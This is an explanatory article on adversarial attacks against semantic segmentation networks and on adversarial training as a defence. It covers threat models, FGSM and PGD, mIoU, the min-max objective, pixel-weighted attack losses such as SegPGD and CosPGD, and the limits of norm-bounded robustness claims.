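# Adversarial training for image segmentation networks and what it must assume about the attack

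## Segmentation networks, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Automated driving, video surveillance and medical imaging all use neural networks for it. An attacker can easily make such a network mislabel almost the whole scene by adding a computed pattern to the image that is too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the main attempt at a remedy, attacks the network while it is still learning and teaches it to label the attacked images correctly. The defender must therefore choose a specific attack to train on before knowing what a real adversary will do.

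*Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) tested a normally trained network that labelled 93.4% of pixels correctly on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of internet photographs with 21 classes. Its accuracy fell to 4.9% under a strong set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The paper's adversarially trained network of the same design still labelled 88.6% of pixels correctly under changes of up to 4. The problem remains open, however. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the premise that existing segmentation models are highly vulnerable, and it again uses adversarial training, this time with a new attack.

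### What a segmentation network outputs

An image classifier produces one score per class for the whole image, while a segmentation network produces one score per class for every pixel. These scores are called logits. For an image w pixels wide and h pixels high, with K possible classes, the network outputs w × h × K logits. It assigns each pixel the class with the highest logit, and these assignments form the segmentation map. Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes filmed from cars, has 19 classes, and researchers often shrink its images to 1024 × 512 pixels. At that size, the network computes about ten million logits per image to classify about 524,000 pixels.

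The design behind this output comes from Long, Shelhamer and Darrell's *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014). They took networks already trained to classify whole images and turned the last layers into convolutions, which apply the same small computation at every position. These networks produced a coarse grid of class scores, with one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction, and further layers enlarged the grid to full resolution. In the version built on the classification network VGG16, each cell depended on a patch of the input 404 pixels across.

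Because those patches are wide and overlap, changing one pixel disturbs the scores of many others, so attackers cannot choose a separate perturbation for each pixel they want misclassified. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, thought this probably gave attackers less freedom than in classification, so they were more surprised that their attacks worked so well.

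Training requires a single number that measures how wrong the output is, usually the cross-entropy loss. At each pixel, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The loss of the image is the average over its pixels.

### Pixel accuracy and mIoU

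Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that receive the right class. It is easy to interpret, but it can be misleadingly high when one class is much more common than the others. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, so a network that labelled everything background would score 74%.

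The more common measure is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class it counts true positives (TP, pixels correctly given the class), false positives (FP, pixels wrongly given it) and false negatives (FN, pixels of the class that the network missed):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and then averages over the classes. The network that labels everything background gets an IoU of 0.74 for background and zero for the other twenty classes, an mIoU of about 3.5%.

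Suppose a ten-by-ten image has 96 pixels of road and 4 of a pedestrian, and an attack makes the network label all 100 pixels road. Pixel accuracy drops from 100% to 96%. The road class has 96 true positives and 4 false positives, so its IoU is 0.96. The person class has no true positives and 4 false negatives, so its IoU is 0. The mIoU therefore drops from 1 to 0.48. A less serious error would be to label 4 road pixels as building along the boundary in an image split evenly between the two. Accuracy is again 96%, but the IoUs are 46/50 for road and 50/54 for building, so the mIoU is 0.92.

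Real networks show the same gap between the scores. One that Long and colleagues trained had a pixel accuracy of 83.0% and an mIoU of 45.4%.

*A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) describes mIoU as free of the class-imbalance problem. That is fair for classes, since a rare class counts as much as a common one. But benchmarks normally add up TP, FP and FN over the entire test set before dividing, so large objects count for more than small ones. Suppose the test set has a second ten-by-ten image, in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian of 40 pixels against 60 pixels of road. The pooled IoU for person is 40/44, or 0.91, and the pooled mIoU is 0.94. Missing the four-pixel pedestrian barely lowers this score either, which is why some researchers also report image-wise mIoU, computed per image and then averaged.

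Real data is more extreme than this example. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a street-scene dataset in which the front wheel of one car fills about 600,000 pixels and an entire other car fills only about 1,000. The paper also traces how the field settled on mIoU. In 2007, the PASCAL VOC challenge used class-averaged pixel accuracy, which ignores false positives, so a network could raise its score by assigning a class to too many pixels. The challenge switched to pooled mIoU in 2008.

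### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a change to an image x that someone has computed in order to make the network's output wrong. Without some restriction the notion is empty, since an attacker could replace the picture altogether. The perturbation set, written Δ, contains all the changes the attacker is assumed to be able to make. The usual choice is

Δ = { δ : no colour value changes by more than ε }

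together with the requirement that x + δ is still a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation limit. Mathematicians call the largest single change the ℓ∞ norm of δ, hence the phrase "ℓ∞-bounded attack". With colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common limit is 8/255: each red, green and blue value may move up or down by 8 of the 255 steps. Some papers keep the 0-to-255 scale and write ε = 8 for the same thing.

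This limit is a rough proxy for changes a person would not notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that gave adversarial training its present form, but called fuller notions of visual similarity an important direction for research. A sticker on a wall exceeds the limit, however harmless it looks, because it changes a few pixels a great deal.

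The threat model is the full set of assumptions the defender makes about the attacker, including the perturbation set, the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge. The goal may be to make the network mislabel as many pixels as possible (an untargeted attack) or to make it produce a particular false map, such as the true scene with the pedestrians missing (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another network and hopes it also works on the target network. Most research on robust segmentation assumes the white-box case. This is a cautious assumption because a network that withstood every allowed perturbation would also withstand those found by an attacker who knew less.

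### FGSM and PGD

Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. Both basic attacks use the same method to compute how the loss changes with each colour value, then adjust the colours to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, does so in one move. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined it as

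δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct labels, L for the loss, and ∇ₓ L for the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each colour value. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. Every value whose increase would raise the loss goes up by the full ε, and every value whose decrease would raise it goes down by ε.

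Their argument for why this works starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by ε·m·n. Each input changes only slightly, but the effect on the output grows with n, and a 1024 × 512 colour image has about 1.6 million inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks, although not linear, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same method to work. The attack's success on several kinds of network supports this explanation.

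FGSM takes little computation, and researchers still use it as a quick check. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses FGSM to test street-scene networks trained on images with altered textures. The accuracy of some networks fell to about 80% of its normal level, then barely changed as the perturbation grew. However, a single-step test is weak evidence of robustness because the slope of the loss at the original image may be a poor guide to where the loss is highest within the perturbation limit.

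Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the slope after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which clips any value that has strayed beyond the limit back to the nearest allowed one. (The name says descent although the attack climbs; it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

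For their colour-image experiments, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the 0-to-255 scale. A red value that starts at 120 in the original picture can therefore range from 112 to 128. If it stands at 127 after a few steps and the slope there is positive, meaning that more red would raise the loss, the next step takes it to 129 and the projection puts it back to 128. If the slope is negative, the step takes it to 125. Every other colour value in the image is updated in the same step, each according to its own slope. FGSM would have moved the red value from 120 to 128 or 112 in a single step, without recalculating the slope along the way.

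PGD can miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly equal loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from image classifiers, and the conjecture is harder to support for segmentation, partly because pixels the network already misclassifies can dominate the gradient of the averaged cross-entropy.

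### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E denotes the average over images x and their correct label maps y. The inner maximisation, in square brackets, is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the defender's problem. The formula for segmentation is the same as for classification, except that y is a map of labels and L is the loss averaged over pixels.

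One training step runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a batch of images together with their correct label maps.
2. It holds the weights fixed and adds a random perturbation, within the limit, to each image.
3. It runs the perturbed images through the network, computes the loss against the correct maps, and finds the slope with respect to the colour values. It takes one PGD step and clips the result. It repeats this k times, with k usually between 2 and 7.
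4. It now holds the perturbed images fixed, runs them through the network once more, finds the slope with respect to the weights, and updates the weights so that the loss falls. The label maps are still the original ones: a road with a perturbation on it is a road.
5. It discards the perturbed images. The next batch meets an attack computed against the new weights.

The last step is why nobody can prepare the attacked images in advance, since a perturbation that fooled the network before a weight update may not fool it afterward. It also adds computation, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Croce and colleagues note that k attack steps multiply the computation of training by k + 1, so their five-step training took six times as much computation per update as normal training.

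Step 4 does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. It states that, for smooth functions, the slope computed at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that their setting does not fully meet the theorem's conditions, since common network components have kinks, which make the functions non-smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, they found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

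If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in Δ can increase the loss on that image much. In practice, this guarantee depends on the defender's choice of attack and of Δ. The highest loss that PGD finds can be well below the true maximum, and the guarantee does not cover changes outside Δ.

### Where the method came from

Adversarial training began with image classification. Szegedy and others, whom Goodfellow and colleagues credit with discovering adversarial examples, had tried training on them, but their attack was too slow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was fast enough. In Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, half of the training loss came from clean images and half from FGSM images. This cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or higher, so the gain came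 from how the perturbation was chosen, not just from disturbing the images.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues replaced FGSM with PGD and stated the min-max objective as the goal. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same type of network after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack but only to 56.1% under FGSM, so the single-step test overstated its robustness by about ten points. White-box access also made attacks stronger. A seven-step attack computed on the network itself cut accuracy to 50.0%, while the same attack computed on a separately trained copy cut it only to 64.2%.

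The first large-scale attacks on segmentation date from 2017. The networks involved have since been replaced, but the questions the attacks raised are still current. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) assigned a random wrong class to each class in an image. They then altered the image slightly, in up to 200 steps, to raise the scores of the wrong classes at pixels the network still classified correctly. One network's mIoU fell from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, mIoU stayed at 65.47%, so the amount of noise alone did not cause the drop. They also applied the perturbations to networks other than the one used to compute them.

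| Network under attack | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU under perturbations computed on FCN-VGG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FCN-VGG itself | 65.49 | 4.09 |
| FCN-VGG, slightly larger training set | 67.09 | 16.36 |
| DeepLab with a VGG backbone | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| DeepLab with a ResNet-101 backbone | 76.11 | 73.98 |
| FCN with an AlexNet backbone | 48.04 | 46.21 |

The damage carries over to networks that share the VGG backbone, the part inherited from an image classifier, and nearly disappears on networks with other backbones. A defender who tested a network only with transfer attacks, which are crafted on a different network, could therefore conclude that it is robust when the attacks failed only because the backbones differ.

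Metzen and colleagues tried a more practical attack, computing a single pattern, with ε = 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, to add to every image from Cityscapes. One pattern made the network output the same false street scene for every image, with 91.0% of pixels matching that scene on images not used to compute the pattern. Another hid 92% of the pixels that the network had labelled as person and left 86% of the rest unchanged. This required weighting the loss almost entirely towards the pedestrian pixels, because they are few. With equal weights, the attack mainly preserved the background and hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels. Metzen and colleagues noted that the method needs exact control over the digital image, so it was not yet an attack on a car in a street.

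In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) made the first systematic comparison of segmentation networks under attack. They tested eight network designs on two datasets, using FGSM and iterative versions equivalent to PGD, with perturbation limits from 0.25 to 32 grey levels. Even perturbations of 0.25 grey levels caused errors in every network. PSPNet, the most accurate network on clean images, was less robust on PASCAL VOC than a version of DeepLab that processed each image at several scales. Robustness also depended on the dataset, since under FGSM at the largest limit PSPNet kept 27.9% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC but 2.5% on Cityscapes. Arnab and colleagues suspected that this was because street scenes look alike, but did not establish it. Iterative attacks did more damage than FGSM in most white-box tests but tended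 to transfer less well.

All three groups attacked networks trained in the ordinary way. Metzen and colleagues mention one earlier study that used adversarial examples to train a segmentation network, a 2016 study of masses in mammograms, which used them to reduce overfitting. Adversarial training as a defence for segmentation came later. Halmosi and colleagues name the DDC-AT method, by Xu and others, as the first work to treat the problem in depth.

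## Deciding which attack to train against

The defender has to specify the attack in full before adversarial training can start. Turning the min-max objective into a training program requires five decisions.

| Choice | Common setting | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Small changes to any or all colour values | The adversary |
| Perturbation limit | 8/255 | The adversary |
| Goal | As many wrong pixels as possible | The adversary |
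| Loss | Cross-entropy, averaged over pixels | Partly the adversary's goal, mostly the search |
| Number of steps | 3 or 7 | The search |

The set, the limit and the goal are assumptions about an attacker, and a real attacker can violate them. The number of steps only determines how thoroughly the training program searches for a damaging perturbation. An attacker with a week to work on one image can take far more than seven steps.

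The choice of loss depends partly on the attacker's goal and partly on how well the search for an attack works. If the attacker wants a particular false map, the loss has to measure the distance to that map. But several losses can serve the same goal. Croce and colleagues tried alternatives to cross-entropy that also aim for as many wrong pixels as possible, and chose them because they improve the search.

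If colour values run from 0 to 1, the limit on how far an attacker may change each value has to be below 0.5, because a change of 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no network can label that correctly. Mądry and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. Well below 0.5, the choice of limit is mostly convention, and Halmosi and colleagues follow general practice in using 8/255. They also describe attacks that need no limit, because they set a target for the damage, such as 99% of pixels wrong, and look for the smallest change that causes it.

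The attacker's goal varies more in segmentation than in classification. Besides untargeted attacks, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) describes targeted ones that impose a mask of the attacker's choosing and others that delete one class and leave the rest unchanged. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) gives the loss for deletion, which Metzen and colleagues devised. The target for each pixel the network labelled pedestrian is the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel, and every other pixel keeps its label. The loss weights the pedestrian pixels by ω and the others by 1 − ω, so ω sets the balance between hiding the pedestrians and preserving the background.

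The defender must also decide which pixels to include in training and scoring. Researchers often leave out the background. Croce and colleagues object that no real attacker would limit the damage to the remaining pixels, and they train with background as an ordinary class.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Take a network trained on seven-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. An attack can be new to it in three ways.

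- **A new algorithm inside the same set.** The attacker still changes no colour value by more than 8/255, but uses another loss, more steps or another optimiser. An attack with a different goal also belongs here if it respects the limit, since any perturbation it produces was already in the set.
- **A larger limit.** The attacker makes the same kind of change but goes up to, say, 12/255. The new set contains the old one and much more.
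- **A different kind of change.** The attacker sticks a printed patch on a wall, or blurs or crops the image. A patch changes a few pixels far beyond 8/255 and cannot touch the others, so neither set contains the other.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes new attacks under the same threat model from new threat models. It uses the term "unforeseen robustness" for protection against attacks the defender does not know. Training on several attacks at once does not normally aim for this, because it assumes the defender knows all of them beforehand.

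Much of the disagreement about adversarial training comes from mixing these meanings of "attack". In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) wrote that most adversarial training methods can defend only against the specific attack used in training. This is too strong if "attack" means the algorithm. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 classifier on seven-step PGD, and it did about as well under an attack with a quite different loss (46.8% accuracy) as under 20-step PGD. The claim is much more plausible if "attack" means a kind of change, which is probably what Nie and colleagues meant, since they go on to discuss unseen threat models. *Learning to Verify* (2026) makes the more careful claim that protection may weaken when the attack at test time differs from the training attack.

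### If the training program could solve the inner maximisation

Mądry and colleagues hoped to make the algorithm irrelevant. Their argument, spelled out, runs as follows.

1. An attack restricted to the perturbation set Δ can only produce a member of Δ, whatever its algorithm.
2. The inner maximum is at least as large as the loss at any member of Δ.
3. Suppose training makes the inner maximum small, both on the training images and on the images the network meets in use.
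4. Then every attack restricted to Δ causes only a small loss, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

On this argument, the defender needs to know the set of allowed perturbations but not the attack algorithm. The argument is sound, but it gives a weaker guarantee for segmentation than for classification because the loss is averaged over pixels. If a pixel is mislabelled, the network has given its correct class a probability of at most one half, so the pixel's cross-entropy is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is 0.05, at most 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of the pixels can be wrong. An attack then can't replace the whole scene, but it could still remove a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image. A defender who cares about pedestrians therefore has to account for them explicitly in the goal or the loss, even if the search for the worst perturbation is perfect.

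The search for the worst-case perturbation is never perfect. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that trying every allowed perturbation would find the worst-case loss, but that this is usually intractable. At a limit of 8/255, each colour value has up to 17 possible settings, and a 1024 × 512 image has about 1.6 million colour values, so the number of combinations has about 1.9 million digits.

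Training directly lowers only the loss that PGD finds. The true maximum loss may also fall, or the network may change so that PGD misses damaging perturbations that still exist. Carlini and colleagues describe a version of this called gradient masking, in which the gradients that guide the attack become useless.

When Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on FGSM with large perturbation limits, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations this one-step attack produced. They did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD, although both attacks were limited to the same set of perturbations. At small limits, the loss was often close to linear, so FGSM and PGD found similar perturbations and FGSM was a reasonable training attack.

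Segmentation makes the search harder still, since the attack has to flip more than 100,000 pixels at once, ideally in a few steps. Halmosi and colleagues note that any suitable attack can be used for the inner step. Results from Song and colleagues suggest how much the choice matters when the set of allowed perturbations stays the same. They trained networks at 8/255 with five different attacks and tested them with 20-step PGD. For DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC, going from three to seven steps of PGD in training raised mIoU under attack from 21.1% to 25.1%, but lowered clean mIoU from 71.8% to 65.8%. When all five training attacks used seven steps, mIoU under attack ranged from 24.6% to 26.6%. For PSPNet on Cityscapes, the range was wider, from 16.0% to 21.4%. Song and colleagues give a single figure for each network, so differences of about a point may be noise, but the larger ones probably aren't.

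The algorithm therefore matters, but the defender does not have to guess which one the attacker will use. The training attack needs to come close to the true maximum, and any algorithm that does so will work. Even a correct guess would not help much if the attacker then switched to a better algorithm.

### What a better search cannot fix

A better search does not protect the network against perturbations outside the set, as a linear example shows. Suppose a pixel's label depends on a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1 and weighted by 0.01. The network labels the pixel correctly unless an attacker lowers the sum by more than the margin of 3.5.

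An attacker who may change every input by 8/255, about 0.031, can lower the sum by at most

10,000 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 3.14

and fails. In this case the inner maximisation is solved exactly, because every input has moved as far as it can in the harmful direction. No algorithm inside the set will ever succeed. At 9/255 the same calculation gives 3.53, and the attack works.

Now suppose the attacker covers 500 bright inputs with a dark patch that lowers each by 0.8, and leaves the other 9,500 untouched. The sum falls by

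500 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 4.0

and the attack succeeds. The proof that no 8/255 attack works is still correct, but it has no bearing on the patch.

Training on the small changes could even make the patch more dangerous. The damage from a small change everywhere is ε times the total of the weights, here 100, so training can limit the damage by reducing that total. For example, it might produce a different sum with the same margin that uses only 500 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. The total weight is then 50, and the worst 8/255 change lowers the sum by 1.57, half as much as before, but a patch over those 500 inputs lowers it by 40. Real networks are not linear, and training need not produce this result. But robustness to one set of changes does not guarantee robustness to another, so the defender needs a reason for choosing the set.

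### What a defender can know about real attackers

Those grounds are hard to find, partly because the defender moves first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes a defender who trains and fixes the classifier before the adversary searches around a given input. The min-max formula follows this order, since the attacker picks δ after seeing the weights, but δ must come from a set the defender specified beforehand. A real attacker can also choose the kind of change after seeing the finished system.

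The defender also cannot count on secrecy. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that defenders should assume the adversary knows how the defence works. Here that includes knowing which attack was used in training, and an attacker who knows this has good reason to try a different one. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), which covers attacks that change a single pixel by a large amount, finds that defence research is still mostly reactive and that defenders often lag behind attackers.

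Physical attacks also vary widely. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 237 papers available by May 2025. The attacks they list on vehicles and drones include stickers, printed patches, clothing, billboards, manipulated lighting, raindrop patterns on the lens, patterns projected from a distance and a patch carried by a drone. Even a defender who trained only against patches would have to specify their size, where they may appear and the viewing angles at which they must work, since attackers optimise patches to survive changes of viewpoint.

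Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give the example of a surveillance drone looking for camouflaged vehicles. Its operators can train on known patches, but new variants can still get past it. They report that training on physical attacks has shown promise in controlled settings but often generalises poorly to new weather, blocked sensors or unfamiliar objects. They rate the adaptability of adversarial training to novel attacks as low. The rating is their judgement of existing literature, most of which concerns classifiers and object detectors.

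Records of past attacks might narrow the choice, but there are few, and they suggest that attackers use methods other than small computed perturbations. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, collected the prominent cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. A man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers also went through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

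In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) found that work on image classification had cited the founding paper on adversarial examples more than 7,700 times, but they also found a "striking absence of documented cases" in which gradient-based examples caused harm in production. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion, where an outsider has no access to the model's gradients.

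This evidence is weaker than it appears, because all three sources rely in part on work by Apruzzese and others and so are not independent. The phishing sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would not have included an attack that fooled the detector completely. None of the cases involves a segmentation network. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also expect that the risk may change as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems. Still, masks, wigs, crops and blurs all lie outside the 8/255 set, so a defender who chose a set based on recorded real attacks would not choose that one.

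### What a defence can claim

Because of this kind of uncertainty, Maag and colleagues gave a general warning that segmentation defences, which are designed for and tested against specific types of attack, might perform poorly against new ones even if they are highly robust to the attacks their designers had in mind. The earlier paper by Maag and Fischer adds that such a defence gives no information about this weakness. Neither paper tests the warning. Both include it in their reviews of related work, as a reason to use a detector based on the network's uncertainty instead. "Specific attack" also means different things for the different defences they discuss. One defence reconstructs masked parts of the image and is meant only to stop patches, so its specific attack is a kind of change. For adversarial training, the phrase could refer to the algorithm, the limit or the set.

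The standard reply is that every security claim has to be specific. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a stated threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an unrestricted attacker could alter the network's weights. An attack outside the stated threat model therefore does not break the defence. If a paper claims robustness to changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.5, a critic who succeeds with small ℓ∞ changes has learned something useful about the defence's practical value but has not disproved the claim. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise argues that attack success rates for robots and vehicles are meaningful only under a defined threat model and are not directly comparable across different ones.

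If a network was trained and advertised as robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255, its defender can fairly answer a patch attack by saying that patches are outside the claim. The defender can't say this about a new algorithm that stays within 8/255, because the claim covered every algorithm within that limit. There is also the question of whether the claimed robustness is worth having. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore calls for a threat model that is realistic as well as precise, in which the attacker at least knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

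Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. This argument is convincing when the attacker can edit the digital image, but less so when the attacker has only a sticker and cannot alter every pixel. In the linear example, doubling the inputs to 20,000 with the same weights and margin would let the 8/255 attack succeed, while a patch over 400 inputs would lower the sum by only 3.2 and fail.

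How much this matters depends on why someone is training the network. Carlini and colleagues point out that there are reasons besides security to study worst cases, such as finding rare failures that random testing would miss. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. For that purpose, the perturbation set must be well defined, but no real attacker needs to use it. A manufacturer who wants protection against sabotage must also show that the set resembles what saboteurs would do, and so far there is almost no record of real attacks on segmentation networks to compare it with.

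## Building the training attack when every pixel has a label

An attack on a segmentation network has to change at least 100,000 decisions with a single perturbation, according to Croce and colleagues, while an attack on an image classifier has to change only one. Because the network classifies neighbouring pixels using overlapping patches of the image, a colour change that pushes one pixel towards a wrong class may push its neighbour back towards the right one. During training, the attack has only a few steps to resolve these conflicts.

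The loss is also a poorer guide to an attack's success in segmentation than in classification. A higher loss on an image means that a classifier is more likely to get it wrong, but the average loss in segmentation can rise because a few pixels become more wrong while all the others stay right. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) therefore tracked the share of wrong pixels during an attack as well as the loss.

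Since then researchers have proposed several replacements for the averaged cross-entropy, most of which change how much each pixel counts. These replacements produce clearly better attacks, but researchers disagree about whether training on those attacks makes a network more robust.

### Why pixels that are already wrong dominate

Take one pixel with logits u₁ to u_K and correct class y. The softmax function gives class k the probability p_k = e^(u_k) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ), so the cross-entropy is

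L = −log p_y = −u_y + log Σⱼ e^(uⱼ)

Now differentiate with respect to one logit, u_k. The first term contributes −1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes e^(u_k) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ), which is p_k again. The slope is therefore p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class, and the length of the whole gradient is

‖∇L‖ = √( (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k² ), summing over the wrong classes

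With only two classes, the wrong one has probability 1 − p_y, and the gradient's length simplifies to √2 · (1 − p_y). If the network gives a pixel's correct class a probability of 0.9, the length is 0.14. If that probability falls to 0.01, the length is 1.40, ten times as large, even though the pixel is already misclassified and lowering the probability further doesn't help the attack. With more classes, the length also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the wrong ones, but Croce and colleagues prove that its upper and lower bounds both rise as p_y falls.

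PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the colours. By the chain rule, this is a sum over all pixels of the effect of the colours on each pixel's logits, weighted by that pixel's logit gradient. Suppose an attack has made the network misclassify 10,000 of 100,000 pixels, and the probability of the correct class is now 0.01 at those pixels and 0.9 at the other 90,000. The misclassified pixels have a total weight of about 14,000 and the others about 12,700, so a tenth of the image has more influence on the next step than the rest. These weights are only a rough guide, because the effect of the colours on the logits also varies between pixels. PGD uses only the sign of the sum, so the step depends on the balance between pixels and not on the overall size of the loss.

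### Masks and changing weights

The most direct remedy is to leave out the wrong pixels, as Xie and colleagues did in their 2017 attack. Masked cross-entropy, which Croce and colleagues tested for attacks with a perturbation limit, does this with a factor that is 1 or 0:

L = [1 if the pixel is currently right, else 0] · (−log p_y)

The drawback is that once a misclassified pixel is dropped from the loss, nothing keeps it misclassified. The next attack step may make the network classify it correctly again, at which point the mask returns it to the loss, and the attack can keep switching the pixel between right and wrong.

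The balanced masked loss is a variant of the mask that targets mIoU. An attacker cannot optimise pooled mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on the whole test set. But the IoU of a class is never more than TP / (TP + FN), the share of that class's pixels that the network labels correctly. The balanced loss lowers this upper bound by dividing each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. If road pixels are a hundred times as common as pedestrian pixels, one pedestrian pixel then counts as much as a hundred road pixels.

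SegPGD keeps the wrong pixels but gives them less weight at first. At step t of T, the attack does the following.

1. It runs the current image through the network and splits the pixels into right and wrong.
2. It sets λ = (t − 1) / 2T.
3. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each right pixel by 1 − λ and that of each wrong pixel by λ, and averages over the image.
4. It takes an ordinary PGD step on this loss and clips the result.

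In a seven-step attack, the weight λ on misclassified pixels rises from 0 in the first step to 0.21 in the fourth and 0.43 in the last, while the weight on correctly classified pixels falls from 1 to 0.79 and then 0.57. Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at zero works badly because misclassified pixels revert to being classified correctly, and that a constant λ does not reliably help either. Logarithmic and exponential schedules did about as well as the linear one.

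SegPGD corrects the imbalance less than its weights suggest, because they multiply gradients that already differ tenfold. In the two-class example, the pixel at 0.01 again has more influence than the pixel at 0.9 from the third of the seven steps onwards (0.20 against 0.12 at the third step). This may help prevent reversals, but most of the change from plain PGD therefore comes from the early steps.

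### Smooth weights

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to the hard split. A pixel at 0.51 and a pixel at 0.49 are almost equally close to flipping, yet SegPGD puts them in different groups, and a pixel that crosses the line changes its weight abruptly. CosPGD replaces the split with the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and a vector that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

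L = ( p_y / ‖p‖ ) · (−log p_y)

where ‖p‖ is the length of the vector of probabilities. The factor is close to 1 for a confidently right pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one, and changes gradually in between. Over 100 steps against a normally trained DeepLabv3, the direction of the gradient changed less often under CosPGD than under PGD or SegPGD. PGD lowered that network's mIoU to 6.8%, SegPGD to 2.7% and CosPGD to almost zero.

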